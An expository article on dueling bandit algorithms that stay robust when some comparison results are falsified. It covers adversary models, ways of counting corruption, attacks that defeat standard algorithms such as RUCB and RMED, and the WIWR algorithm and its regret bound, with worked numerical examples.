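# Dueling bandit algorithms that withstand corrupted comparison feedback

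## Learning from duels when some results are falsified

A dueling bandit is an online learning problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Yue and Joachims introduced it in 2009 as a variant of the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner picks one option, or arm, per round and receives a numerical reward. The dueling version suits settings where options are easier to compare than to score. Saha and Gaillard (2022) point out in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* that people can say which of two items they prefer more easily than they can rate each out of ten. Search engines, recommender systems and the fine-tuning of language models on human preferences all use this kind of feedback.

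Some comparison feedback is false. Click fraud and fake reviews are common in commercial systems, and a rater who wants a language model to behave badly can deliberately vote for the worse answer. The losses of a corruption-robust algorithm stay small when an adversary falsifies a few results, and rise in a controlled way as the adversary falsifies more.

### Three answers, shown two at a time

Suppose a website has three candidate answers, X, Y and Z, to the same question and shows each visitor two of them. A preference matrix P describes the visitors' tastes, where P(i, j) is the probability that answer i beats answer j.

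| | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Y** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| **Z** | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The learner does not know these numbers. Each round it picks a pair of arms and sees a single vote. X is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals with probability above 1/2. An arm's gap, Δ, is the winner's probability of beating that arm minus 1/2, so Δ(X) = 0, Δ(Y) = 0.1 and Δ(Z) = 0.2. Some problems have no Condorcet winner, for example if X usually beat Y, Y usually beat Z and Z usually beat X. The learner would then need another target, such as the arm with the highest Borda score (its average probability of beating a random opponent).

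Regret is the running total of what the learner loses by showing arms worse than the best one. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, define it as the sum over T rounds of Δ(uₜ) + Δ(vₜ), where uₜ and vₜ are the two arms shown in round t. Showing Y against Z adds 0.3 to regret, and showing X against Y adds 0.1. Showing X against itself adds no regret but gives the learner no new information, and a learner that has found the winner settles there. A learner that always drew both arms at random would add 0.2 a round on average, or 200,000 over a million rounds. Regret that grows in proportion to T in this way means the learner never improves.

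A duel can also be less informative than a pull in an ordinary bandit, where pulling a bad arm adds regret but helps to place that arm relative to the best one. A vote between Y and Z carries no information about X, because the Condorcet condition imposes no order on the losing arms. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the learner can incur regret from such a duel and come no closer to finding the winner.

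### Why regret grows like log T or like √T

When the preference matrix never changes, learning that X beats Y is like telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one. After n duels, the observed win rate is within roughly 1/√n of the true rate, so detecting a gap of Δ from 50% takes on the order of 1/Δ² duels, or about 100 here, where Δ = 0.1. The learner also needs to be very sure, since wrongly dropping X could add regret in every remaining round. The chance of a misleading tally shrinks exponentially as n grows, so reducing it to about 1 in T takes about log T/Δ² duels. Each of those duels adds Δ to the regret, so ruling out one arm adds about log T/Δ, and the total is the sum of log T/Δ over the losing arms. A matching lower bound has been known since 2012, so an algorithm that works on every such problem can improve only the constants.

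With a million rounds, log T is about 13.8, so the three answers come to around 13.8 × (10 + 5) = 207, ignoring constants.

When an adversary chooses a new preference matrix every round, the learner competes with the best single arm in hindsight and can no longer stop exploring on the basis of early results. The adversary can also set the gaps between K arms according to the number of rounds T, for example at about √(K/T). Telling the arms apart then takes on the order of K × (T/K) = T duels, which is the whole run, so the learner loses about √(K/T) per round and about √(KT) in total. The learner would detect larger gaps sooner and lose less per mistake with smaller ones, so this is the hard case. For three arms and a million rounds, √(KT) is 1,732, roughly eight times the figure above, and the ratio grows with T. The log T rate relies on gaps that stay fixed as T grows, which an adversary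 need not provide.

Falsified feedback lies between these cases. The true preferences are fixed and most votes are genuine, but an adversary replaces some of them. An algorithm built for the fully adversarial case guarantees only the √T regret rate, even if just three votes in a million are fake. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether a learner can keep the log T rate, with additional regret that depends on the corruption level C, the total amount of falsified feedback. They also want the algorithm to be corruption-agnostic, meaning that it does not need to know C in advance.

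The corruption model comes from ordinary bandits. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced it in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, along with an algorithm that does not need to know the corruption level C and has a regret bound about KC times the bound for honest rewards, where K is the number of arms. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved this to a bound of order KC plus the honest-case bound, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 arms and C = 50, the first bound multiplies the honest-case bound by about 500, while the second adds a term of order 500. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes the additive form as the standard benchmark.

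Papers on dueling bandits adopted the symbol C and the term "adversary", but their definitions differ in what the adversary sees before acting, what it alters, and what is summed to get C.

### What the adversary sees

In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, nature first draws a result for every pair of arms. The adversary sees all these results and the whole history of the game, and can reverse as many results as it likes. The learner then chooses a pair and sees its result, which may have been reversed. This adversary is weak in the sense that it must decide what to falsify before seeing the learner's choice.

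Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a strong adversary, which sees the learner's two chosen arms and the true label before deciding whether to flip the label. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary bandits, separating adversaries who fix the corruption of every action before the learner draws one from those who choose it afterwards.

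The weak adversary is more powerful than its name suggests. Agarwal and colleagues give theirs unlimited computing power and perfect recall, and in the model of Lykouris and colleagues the adversary even knows the probabilities with which the learner is about to choose. It lacks only the outcome of the learner's random draw. If the learner chooses by a fixed rule, a weak adversary can work out the next pair and act exactly as a strong one would, so robust algorithms for the weak setting randomise their choices.

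Which model fits depends on the attacker. Di and colleagues object that a real attacker usually reacts to the pair on display, and this seems right for human raters, since someone who votes maliciously between two answers sees both. Lykouris and colleagues motivate their model with click fraud, but even there the attacker reacts to what the platform has shown, because a bot triggers an ad with repeated searches and then withholds the click. The weak model fits better when the attacker has to commit early, for instance by planting fake results in bulk.

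### What the adversary alters

In all the dueling models so far, the adversary changes the result, so the learner may read Y when the vote was for X. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead places the corruption in the opinion behind the vote. Each option a has a utility μ(a), and a link function σ turns a difference in utility into a probability of winning. Corruption adds a shift c to the difference, so that a beats b with probability σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c). The adversary may set c after seeing the pair, which makes it strong in the sense above, but it can only change the probability of each vote. The effect of a given shift depends on the slope of σ (Di and colleagues write κ for the smallest slope).

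The three answers show how much the two kinds of tampering differ. Under the linear link σ(x) = (1 + x)/2, which Cheng and colleagues use in one of their proofs, X beats Y with probability 0.6 when their utilities differ by 0.2. Shifting that difference by −0.1 lowers X's chance of winning to 0.55, so X still looks like the better answer. Making Y look as good as X really is, so that X wins only 40% of the time, takes a shift of −0.4 in every duel. An adversary who flips labels can get the same 40% by reversing one in three of X's wins, an average of 0.2 flips per duel. Over 100 duels, the same distortion requires 40 units of utility shift or 20 flipped labels, and each paper uses C for its own total.

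The motives also differ. Cheng and colleagues consider people who are honest but misjudge what they like, and a small shift in utility is a reasonable way to model that. A voter who reports the opposite of what they think is closer to committing fraud.

### What C counts

The papers that model corruption as flipped results count the flips in three ways. Agarwal and colleagues define C as the number of flipped results over all pairs in the matrix, whether or not the learner played them. They show that their regret bound depends only on C₁, the number of flips in pairs that contain the Condorcet winner. Saha and Gaillard use this smaller count and call it C. Di and colleagues count only the flipped labels that the learner received.

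Suppose there are 10 arms and the learner is about to play the winner against one of the other nine, drawn at random. A weak adversary doesn't know which opponent will be drawn, so to guarantee that the winner loses, it must make the winner lose to all nine. This takes at most nine reversals, and 5.4 on average if the winner beats each opponent 60% of the time, because some of the honest results already go against the winner. A strong adversary sees the pair first, so it reverses at most one result, and 0.6 on average. The weak adversary therefore needs nine times as many reversals, both in the worst case and on average.

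The table applies each rule to a single round, taking each pair once and assuming that every reversal was needed.

| What the adversary reverses in the round | All pairs (Agarwal and colleagues, C) | Winner's pairs (Agarwal and colleagues, C₁; Saha and Gaillard, C) | Labels the learner received (Di and colleagues, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine of the winner's results, one of which the learner plays | 9 | 9 | 1 |
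| Only the duel the learner plays, winner against another arm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the duel the learner plays, between two losing arms | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the attack in the top row lasts 100 rounds, C is 900 by the matrix counts and 100 by the count of received labels, although the learner sees the same 100 false votes. A regret bound of C in the matrix count then equals a bound of 9C in received labels. The order reverses in the bottom row, because tampering among the losing arms adds nothing to the winner-only count but adds one per round under the rule of Di and colleagues. Neither count is always larger, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. Di and colleagues nonetheless use the same letter C for all these papers' bounds in their comparison table, and a reader who compares those bounds directly will misjudge how the algorithms rank.

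The number of reversals needed to spoil a duel also depends on how evenly the learner spreads its choices. An adversary who reverses just one of the nine results, picked at random, spoils one duel in nine, so it still needs nine reversals per spoiled duel on average. But if the learner picks the same opponent 90% of the time, a weak adversary who knows this can reverse that one result and spoil the duel nine times out of ten.

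For ordinary bandits, Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues count only the largest change the adversary makes to any one arm's reward in each round, so corrupting every arm at once counts no more than corrupting one. Agarwal and colleagues instead sum over pairs. Their C is random because the adversary reacts to chance events during the run, and their bound is stated in terms of the value C actually takes.

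### Which preferences measure the loss

When some votes are false, the learner can be judged by the true preference matrix or by the corrupted one that the votes appear to come from. Suppose there are two answers, X and Y, and every honest visitor prefers X. In each of 1,000 rounds the adversary tosses a coin and reverses the result on heads, making about 500 reversals in all. The votes now look like tosses of a fair coin, so no algorithm can learn from them which answer is better. A learner that guesses shows Y in half of its slots. Each showing of Y adds 0.5 to the regret under the true preferences, for a total of about 500. The regret is zero under the corrupted preferences, because they rate the two answers as equally good.

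Gupta and colleagues use the ordinary-bandit version of this construction to explain how algorithms built for adversarial rewards can guarantee regret of order √T under any amount of corruption, even though regret measured by the true rewards must grow at least in proportion to C. The √T guarantee applies to regret measured by the corrupted rewards. On an instance like this one, those algorithms incur large regret on the uncorrupted rounds and offset it on the falsified rounds, where the worse arm appears to win.

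Lykouris and colleagues measure regret on the corrupted rewards because the learner in their model collects them. This is the right choice for some kinds of corruption. In one of their examples, a restaurant becomes less pleasant during construction next door. Diners who go there in those weeks do have a worse time, and a recommender should take that into account. A fake review from a competitor, however, doesn't reflect any diner's experience. Gupta and colleagues argue that for click fraud and fake reviews the goal is to do well on the uncorrupted rewards, and the same reasoning applies to malicious votes. Agarwal and colleagues, like Di and colleagues, measure regret by the true preferences.

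Saha and Gaillard show that regret under the true preferences exceeds regret under the corrupted ones by at most C. An adversarial guarantee of √T on the corrupted regret therefore becomes, at worst, √T plus C on the true regret. They explain that a 2021 bound by Zimmert and Seldin for ordinary bandits has a corruption term that grows like √C, rather than linearly in C like their own, because it bounds the corrupted regret. The two bounds are therefore not directly comparable.

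Printed bounds can also differ because papers define regret differently. Agarwal and colleagues add the gaps of both chosen arms, while Saha and Gaillard take half the sum, so the same run has twice the regret in the first paper. Agarwal and colleagues call their version "strong regret", a term unrelated to strong adversaries. Weak regret counts only the better of the two chosen arms. Di and colleagues also sum over both arms, as does *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026), but they measure the loss in underlying reward, not in probability of winning. Under the straight-line link, one showing of X against Y adds 0.2 to the regret as defined by Di and colleagues, 0.1 as defined by Agarwal and colleagues, and 0.05 as defined by Saha and Gaillard.

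## How a few false results defeat standard algorithms

With only X and Y on offer, an adversary who reverses one in three of X's wins swaps their win rates of 60% and 40%. Agarwal and colleagues give the recipe for any gap Δ. Each time the better arm wins, the adversary reverses the result with probability 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ), and it never touches the worse arm's wins. The better arm then appears to win with probability

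(1/2 + Δ) × (1 − 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ)) = 1/2 − Δ.

The corrupted votes have exactly the same distribution as honest votes would if Y were better than X by Δ, so no statistical test on the votes can detect the corruption. The adversary reverses a fraction 2Δ of the duels on average.

The adversary has to maintain the disguise only until the learner has mostly stopped playing X. An algorithm with log T regret reaches that point after about log T/Δ² duels, because playing the apparent loser for longer would add too much regret if the votes were honest. At 2Δ reversals per duel, the adversary needs about 2 log T/Δ reversals. Ignoring constants, with Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the adversary corrupts about 1,400 duels and reverses the result in about 280 of them. The learner then compares Y with itself, which adds 0.2 to the regret in each later round, or about 200,000 by the end. With honest votes,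 its regret would be on the order of 138. In a run ten times as long, the adversary needs about 46 more reversals, and the regret rises to about two million.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) describes attacks on ordinary bandit algorithms in which the total corruption also grows only like log T. Agarwal and colleagues use the disguise against four well-known dueling bandit algorithms, and each incurs regret proportional to T after corruption of order log T/Δ.

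### Algorithms that discard the better arm

Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, proposed Interleaved Filter, which explores first and then commits to one arm. It picks a candidate at random and plays it against each remaining arm in turn. For each pair it tracks the observed win rate and an interval of ±√(log(1/δ)/t) around it, where t is the number of duels so far and δ = 1/(TK²). Once 1/2 falls outside that interval, it removes the losing arm for good, and if the loser was the candidate, the winner takes its place. When one arm is left, it plays that arm against itself until round T.

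When the votes are honest, the choice of δ keeps the probability of ending with the wrong arm below 1/T. Such a mistake adds regret at most proportional to T, so it adds only a constant to the expected regret. This reasoning assumes that mistakes come from chance alone. Under the disguise, the algorithm is almost certain to remove X, and it never compares X again, so later honest votes can't correct the error. In the two-answer example, the margin shrinks to 0.1 after about 1,500 duels. By then the adversary has reversed about 300 results and doesn't need to reverse any more.

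*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) replaces the single candidate with an average opponent. Its algorithm takes the arm with the fewest recorded duels, plays it against a random active arm, and tracks each arm's average win rate. When the margins around the best and worst averages no longer overlap, it removes the worst arm and deletes every recorded duel that involved it. The algorithm is meant for preferences that are not fully transitive, and in simulations it handled them much better than Interleaved Filter. This robustness doesn't help here, because the falsified votes between X and Y are consistent with each other.

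Beat the Mean takes longer to fool. With two arms, the random opponent is the arm itself half the time, and those duels don't show which arm is better. X's average therefore settles at 45% and Y's at 55%, and the margins separate after about 12,200 rounds. X meets Y in half of those rounds, but a weak adversary can't tell in advance which ones, so it must disguise the X–Y result in all of them. This takes about 2,400 reversals, or a quarter of one percent of a million votes.

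### Algorithms whose next pair the adversary can predict

The other two algorithms never remove an arm permanently. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) introduced RUCB, which adds a bonus of √(α ln t/N) to each observed win rate, where N is the number of duels between the two arms, t is the current round and α is a constant above 1/2. RUCB picks a champion from the arms whose win rate plus bonus is at least 1/2 against every rival. It then picks as opponent the arm with the highest win rate plus bonus against the champion. If no rival's total reaches 1/2, the champion plays itself.

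Under the disguise, X soon fails to qualify. But the bonus grows slowly with t, so X occasionally qualifies again and gets another duel with Y. If the adversary stopped interfering, uncorrupted wins in these duels would gradually bring X back. The adversary therefore has to stay for the whole run, though it rarely has to act. With α = 0.6, X and Y meet about 550 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 280 times in the remaining 990,000.

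A weak adversary can identify these rounds in advance because, with two arms, the past results determine the next pair. RUCB may draw its champion at random when several arms qualify, but whichever of the two arms it draws, the other is the opponent.

*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) proposed RMED, which is just as predictable. RMED scores each arm by the evidence that it is not the winner. For each opponent that has won at least half of its duels with the arm, it multiplies the number of duels by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed win rate is from a fair coin's, and adds the results. An arm remains a candidate while its score is within about log t of the lowest score. RMED goes through the candidates in a fixed order, and past results determine each one's opponent. At a win rate of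 40%, each duel adds about 0.02 to X's score, so X uses up its allowance of 13.8 after about 690 duels.

The table applies each algorithm's rule to the example, with Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds. It assumes that X's observed win rate against Y stays at its average of 40%, and it sets RMED's optional extra allowance to zero.

| Algorithm | What keeps X from playing Y | Duels between X and Y | Reversed results the learner receives |
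|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Permanent removal | 1,500 | 300 |
| Beat the Mean | Permanent removal | 6,100 | 1,200 |
| RUCB (α = 0.6) | Optimistic win rate below 1/2 | 830 | 170 |
| RMED | Evidence score above log t | 690 | 140 |

An attacker needs fewer false results to defeat RMED than any of the other three algorithms because RMED explores the least. Komiyama and colleagues prove that any algorithm with consistently low regret needs at least roughly as many duels as RMED to rule out an arm. Such an algorithm could explore for longer so that an attacker needs more false results, but its regret would then be higher when all the feedback is honest.

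### Every algorithm loses something of order C

Agarwal and colleagues also use the disguise to show that no algorithm can avoid all loss from corruption. The proof compares two cases. In one, X is better by Δ, and an adversary disguises the results of the first C/(2Δ) rounds, which takes C reversals on average. In the other, Y is better by Δ and all results are genuine.

During those rounds the votes have the same distribution in both worlds. A learner can act only on the votes and its own random draws, so the expected number of times it shows X is the same in both worlds, and so is the expected number for Y. With two slots per round, these two numbers add up to C/Δ. Each slot that shows Y adds Δ to the regret in the first world, and each slot that shows X adds Δ in the second. The expected regrets in the two worlds therefore sum to C, so at least one of them is C/2 or more.

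With Δ = 0.1 and C = 280, the disguise lasts 1,400 rounds. The number of reversals stays close to 280, with a standard deviation of about 15 across runs. Regret over the 1,400 rounds is at least 140 in one of the two worlds.

A learner that follows the votes does well in the honest world but incurs regret of nearly C in the corrupted one, while a learner that distrusts them can limit the damage from fraud but incurs more regret when voters are honest. An algorithm that keeps the log T rate on honest votes effectively follows them, so its regret in the corrupted world is at least C minus its small regret in the honest one. This bound adds little when C is small. In the example, regret with honest votes is already on the order of 138, so the bound adds nothing for an adversary with only 50 reversals.

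Knowing C in advance does not help the learner, because at most C results are false in both worlds. Randomizing its choices does not help either, since the argument already averages over them. The adversary needs no information about the learner. It could toss all its coins before the first round and apply them to whatever results come up, so the bound covers both weak and strong adversaries. When each duel comes with a context, the unavoidable loss also depends on the number of features and on κ, the smallest slope of the link function.

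The four standard algorithms do far worse than this minimum. A few hundred reversals must add hundreds to any learner's regret, but they add about 200,000 to Interleaved Filter's. The robust algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues propose in the same paper closes much of this gap by never eliminating an arm and by randomising its choice of pairs.

### An attack that promotes a chosen arm

Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *Dueling Bandit*, consider an attacker who makes the best arm look worse so that RUCB favours one particular arm, which may be the worst of all K. The attacker is a strong adversary, but can change only the result of the pair the learner plays. They present this as a restriction compared with an adversary who can alter every pair. But the version of RUCB they attack draws its champion partly at random, and an attacker who waits for the draw never wastes a reversal on a pair the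 learner doesn't play.

The attacker changes only the results of duels between the target arm and another arm. It replaces each of these results with a random one in which the target wins with a probability the attacker chooses, above 1/2. It doesn't need to know the true preferences. RUCB then runs correctly on a preference matrix in which the target is the Condorcet winner, so it converges on the target as it would on a genuine winner.

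RUCB drops each of the K − 1 other arms after on the order of ln T duels with the target, so the attacker reverses at most order K ln T results. RUCB also plays the roughly K²/2 pairs that exclude the target, for order K² ln T rounds in total, but the attacker doesn't need to reverse any of those results. In the remaining rounds, RUCB plays the target against itself.

Replacing each result with a fresh coin toss wastes some reversals, because it sometimes turns a win for the target into a loss. If the target wins 40% of its duels and the attacker wants 60%, independent tosses reverse 52% of results, while reversing only losses would take 20%. Lyu and colleagues assume the attacker reverses only losses when they estimate how many reversals the attack needs. The choice of method changes the constant but not the K ln T rate.

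Their simulations used 10 arms, 500,000 rounds, α = 0.6 and preference matrices generated from a fixed ranking. The attacker targeted the lowest-ranked arm and raised its win rate against the true winner from 5% to 95%. By RUCB's formula, the true winner then drops out after about 39 duels with the target, about 35 of which the attacker reversed. Regret in these experiments increases by 1 each time an arm other than the winner appears, whatever its gap. It stayed near zero without the attack and grew by about 2 per round with it, the maximum possible, for a total of about a million. If regret is measured by gaps instead, showing the target twice adds 0.9 per round, or about 450,000 over the run.

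Lyu and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, with three runs for each value. The attack required less corruption as the attacker made the target arm win more often, because RUCB needed fewer duels to drop the other arms. It required more when there were more arms or α was larger. The growth rates match their theorems, but all the data are synthetic, and RUCB is the only algorithm they attack.

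### Adding a margin for false results

The proposed defence, Attack-Aware RUCB, changes one line of RUCB. It takes as input an upper limit A on how many results the attacker can reverse, and adds αA√(ln t)/(K²N) to every optimistic win rate. With A = 0 it is ordinary RUCB. Lyu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order K² ln T + A√(ln T).

The need to know A is a serious limitation, since a platform rarely knows how many of its votes are fraudulent. Lyu and colleagues argue that the learner must know such a limit, because nobody can separate noise from manipulation by an adversary with unlimited power. Their argument shows only that a limit must exist, not that the learner must know it. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues works without knowing the amount of corruption, and its regret still rises only in proportion to that amount.

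The margin is also too small for practical run lengths. An attacker who reverses A of the N duels between two arms can shift the observed win rate by A/N. The extra term covers that shift only when α√(ln t)/K² is at least 1, so the proof starts to apply only after exp(K⁴/α²) rounds. For the 10 arms and α = 0.6 used in the experiments, that number has about 12,000 digits, and at 500,000 rounds the margin covers about 2% of the worst-case shift. The bound is correct in the limit, but the order notation hides this waiting period as a constant.

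The experiments show better results than this suggests. With the budget A set to 10√T, about 7,100 reversals, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. It also stayed well below the linear worst case when Lyu and colleagues raised the budget from 5√T to 50√T, and across runs of 100,000 to a million rounds. However, they do not compare the defended algorithm with any other robust algorithm or describe the attack they ran against it.

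The formula suggests that a determined attacker would still succeed. If the attacker makes the target beat the true winner 95% of the time, the extra margin keeps the winner in contention for about 480 duels, up from 39, and the attacker needs about 430 reversals to remove it, up from about 35. Removing all nine of the target's rivals this way would take fewer than 4,000 reversals, well within the budget of 7,100 that the margin is supposed to withstand. For the margin to cover the full shift at 500,000 rounds, α would have to be about 28, and RUCB would then need roughly 46 times as many duels to drop a bad arm, even if no votes were corrupted.

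## An algorithm that never discards an arm

Agarwal and colleagues call their robust algorithm Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR). "Recourse" means that an arm with a bad record keeps getting duels, so false results can hurt its record but cannot eliminate it. The idea comes from BARBAR, the ordinary-bandit algorithm for which Gupta and colleagues proved the KC bound. BARBAR divides the run into epochs and estimates every arm's gap from the rewards in each one. In the next epoch, it plays an arm with estimated gap Δ̂ about 1/Δ̂² times, up to a constant, at random moments.

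BARBAR doesn't carry over directly to duels, because a duel measures an arm's gap only if the opponent is the Condorcet winner, and the learner doesn't know which arm that is. WIWR therefore has to find the winner and measure the gaps in the same rounds.

### One anchor and one random challenger

WIWR always has one arm as its current guess at the Condorcet winner, which Agarwal and colleagues call the anchor. It picks the first anchor at random. Every round then follows the same steps:

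1. WIWR draws a challenger at random, with probability proportional to 1/Δ̂², where Δ̂ is the challenger's estimated gap.
2. It plays the challenger against the anchor and adds the result to a running tally for that pair.
3. If the challenger has now won more than half of all duels between the two, it becomes the new anchor.

Suppose X is the anchor among the three answers X, Y and Z, and WIWR has correctly estimated the gaps of Y and Z at 0.1 and 0.2. Its estimate of X's gap is 1/16, the smallest it allows at that stage. The weights 1/Δ̂² are 256 for X, 100 for Y and 25 for Z, so the challenger is X in 67% of rounds, Y in 26% and Z in 7%. Rounds that compare X with itself add no regret. Y and Z get roughly as many duels as it takes to measure their gaps.

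An estimated gap cannot exceed 1/2, so no arm's probability of being the challenger falls to zero. This prevents the attack that works against Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, in which a few hundred or a few thousand false results permanently remove X.

WIWR draws the challenger at random, so a weak adversary can work out the anchor from past results but not the challenger. This blocks the attack on RUCB and RMED, whose next pair the adversary can predict. If the adversary reverses the result between X and Y in every round of the example, only 26% of its reversals reach the learner. The guarantee doesn't cover a strong adversary, because the proof relies on the adversary committing before the draw.

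### A majority is enough to replace the anchor

Interleaved Filter replaces its candidate only when the evidence passes a confidence margin, whereas WIWR needs only a lead of one duel to replace its anchor. Bad luck or fraud can therefore easily dislodge the anchor, but the mistake is also easy to undo. X beats every rival more than half the time, so with enough duels it gains a lasting majority over each of them.

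Suppose an adversary reverses the results of 50 duels between X and Y. Each reversal turns a win for X into a loss, which lowers X's wins minus losses by 2, or by 100 in total. An uncorrupted duel raises this difference by 0.2 on average, so X needs about 500 of them to recover. In general, X needs about 1/Δ uncorrupted duels to offset each false result. RUCB rarely plays an arm that appears to be losing, so those 500 duels could take the rest of a long run. WIWR keeps drawing X as challenger, so X recovers at a steady rate.

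WIWR never resets these tallies. Many uncorrupted results therefore protect X against a late attack, but X also needs enough true wins to outweigh all the false results from the early rounds.

### Epochs that grow, and estimates that start afresh

At the end of epoch m, WIWR recomputes each arm's gap estimate from that epoch's duels alone. If one arm was the anchor for at least half of the epoch, WIWR uses only the duels against that arm. Otherwise, it uses all the duels. An arm's new estimate is 1/2 minus its win rate as challenger, minus one eighth of its previous estimate, or 2⁻ᵐ if that is larger. Subtracting part of the previous estimate makes WIWR err towards playing an arm too often.

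A false result therefore distorts the estimates in its own epoch, and an eighth of that error carries into the next. An adversary who uses all its corruption early, as the attacker of Interleaved Filter does, cannot keep benefiting from it for the rest of the run.

Later epochs are harder to corrupt because they are longer. An arm with estimate Δ̂ gets about λ/Δ̂² turns as challenger in the next epoch, where λ = 2304 ln(40K² log T/δ) and δ is the failure probability that the user accepts. WIWR ensures that at least one arm has the minimum estimate, so the minimum epoch length quadruples from each epoch to the next. The adversary therefore needs about four times as many reversals in each epoch as in the one before to shift a win rate by the same amount.

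The schedule also has a weakness, which WIWR shares with BARBAR. The length of an epoch is the sum of all the arms' turns, so an adversary who makes the losing arms look better also makes the next epoch longer. Gupta and colleagues give an example for BARBAR in which one arm's reward is always 1 and the others' is always 0, and the adversary sets the good arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch. All arms then look equally good, so BARBAR plays them equally often in the next epoch, which is about K times as long as it would have been. This adds regret of order KC, so a tighter analysis could not remove the factor K from BARBAR's bound. Gupta and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could avoid this factor without knowing C.

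Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, reduced the corruption term from order KC to order C by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, gives each bad-looking arm as many turns as BARBAR does and spends the rest of the epoch on the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. They extend the method to several other bandit problems, but not to dueling bandits.

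### The regret bound

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, WIWR's regret is at most of the order of

(K²C/Δmin) ln(1/δ) + Σ (K²/Δᵢ²) ln(K/(δΔᵢ)) ln(1/δ) + Σ (log T/Δᵢ) ln(K log T/δ).

The sums run over the losing arms, and Δmin is the smallest of their gaps. Here C is the number of reversed results in the winner's pairs only. WIWR takes T and δ as inputs but not C.

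The last sum is the price of honest learning. In each epoch a losing arm gets about λ/Δ² turns and adds Δ to the regret each time, for a total of λ/Δ, and a run of T rounds has about log T epochs at most. That matches the best possible rate for honest votes apart from the logarithm that λ contributes. The middle sum depends on neither T nor C, so it matters less and less as the run grows. (The paper's conclusion prints it with Δᵢ unsquared, but the theorem and the proof both have the square.)

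### Flips between two losing arms

An adversary may also reverse results between Y and Z, but these reversals don't increase the bound. Agarwal and colleagues remark that this may surprise some readers.

Y and Z can duel only when one of them is the anchor, so a reversed result between them never reaches the learner while X is the anchor. When Y or Z is the anchor, a reversal may make Z the anchor instead of Y, or prevent that change, but the anchor is a losing arm either way. The reversal doesn't change X's tallies against Y or Z. The next time WIWR draws X, X becomes the anchor if it has a majority over the current anchor.

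The adversary could try to use such flips to choose X's opponent. If earlier corruption has left X behind Z but ahead of Y, the adversary benefits from promoting Z. But each time X then fails to take over, it has dueled Z again, and uncorrupted duels between them reduce X's deficit. The number of failures is still limited by how many results between X and Z the adversary has reversed, and C includes those reversals.

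The gap estimates are safe for a similar reason. In an epoch where X is the anchor at least half of the time, WIWR ignores the duels against other anchors. In other epochs, a false result between Y and Z distorts Z's estimate, but the proof already treats every round with a losing anchor as if an adversary had falsified it, so reversing the result adds no further corruption.

### How the proof works

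The proof has to bound the damage from wrong gap estimates and from rounds with the wrong anchor, although each makes the other worse.

The analysis begins with a threshold epoch, the point from which every epoch has at least 2C/Δmin rounds. Even if all C reversals fall into one such epoch, they can lower X's measured win rate against another arm by at most 2C divided by the epoch's length. This is no more than Δmin, which is too little to hide X's lead. X's estimated gap is therefore at the minimum in every later epoch, whichever arm is the anchor, so no other arm is more likely to be the challenger, and X is chosen with probability at least 1/K. WIWR doesn't detect the threshold, which is used only in the analysis, and behaves the same after it.

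The proof uses the trivial bound of one unit of regret for each round up to two epochs past the threshold. There are at most 256KC/Δmin such rounds.

After the threshold, the proof bounds the number of rounds in which X is not the anchor. X can lose the position, or fail to regain it, only in a duel that leaves it without a majority over its opponent. Each honest duel reduces the deficit by 2Δ on average, so corruption can cause at most about 4C/Δmin such failures. Chance adds a number of order log(1/Δ)/Δ² per arm. After each failure, WIWR takes at most K rounds on average to draw X again, so the total is of order KC/Δmin rounds, plus the part due to chance.

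These rounds also corrupt the gap estimates. When Y is the anchor and Z is the challenger, WIWR may record the result as though Z had played the winner. The recorded result differs from the one Z would have had against X by at most one win, the same error that a single reversal causes. The proof therefore adds the wrong-anchor rounds to the adversary's reversals and treats the sum as the total corruption. The analysis can then reuse the argument for BARBAR, where corruption shifts an estimate in proportion to the corruption's share of the epoch.

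A reversed result between X and Y distorts only Y's estimate, but a round with the wrong anchor can distort the estimates of all K arms. X needs about 1/Δmin duels to offset a false result, and these duels may be K rounds apart, so there can be about KC/Δmin rounds with the wrong anchor. Because each of these rounds can distort K estimates, the regret from them is K times their number, or K²C/Δmin.

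### Ten arms and a million rounds

Suppose K = 10, every losing arm has a gap of 0.1, T is a million and δ = 0.05. The worst possible play compares two losing arms in every round and adds 0.2 to the regret each time, so regret cannot exceed 200,000. The table gives each term of the bound without its hidden constant.

| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Corruption, K²C/Δmin | 1,000 for each reversed result |
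| Corruption, including the factor ln(1/δ) | 3,000 for each reversed result |
| The sum that depends on neither T nor C | 2,050,000 |
| Honest learning, log T | 9,900 |

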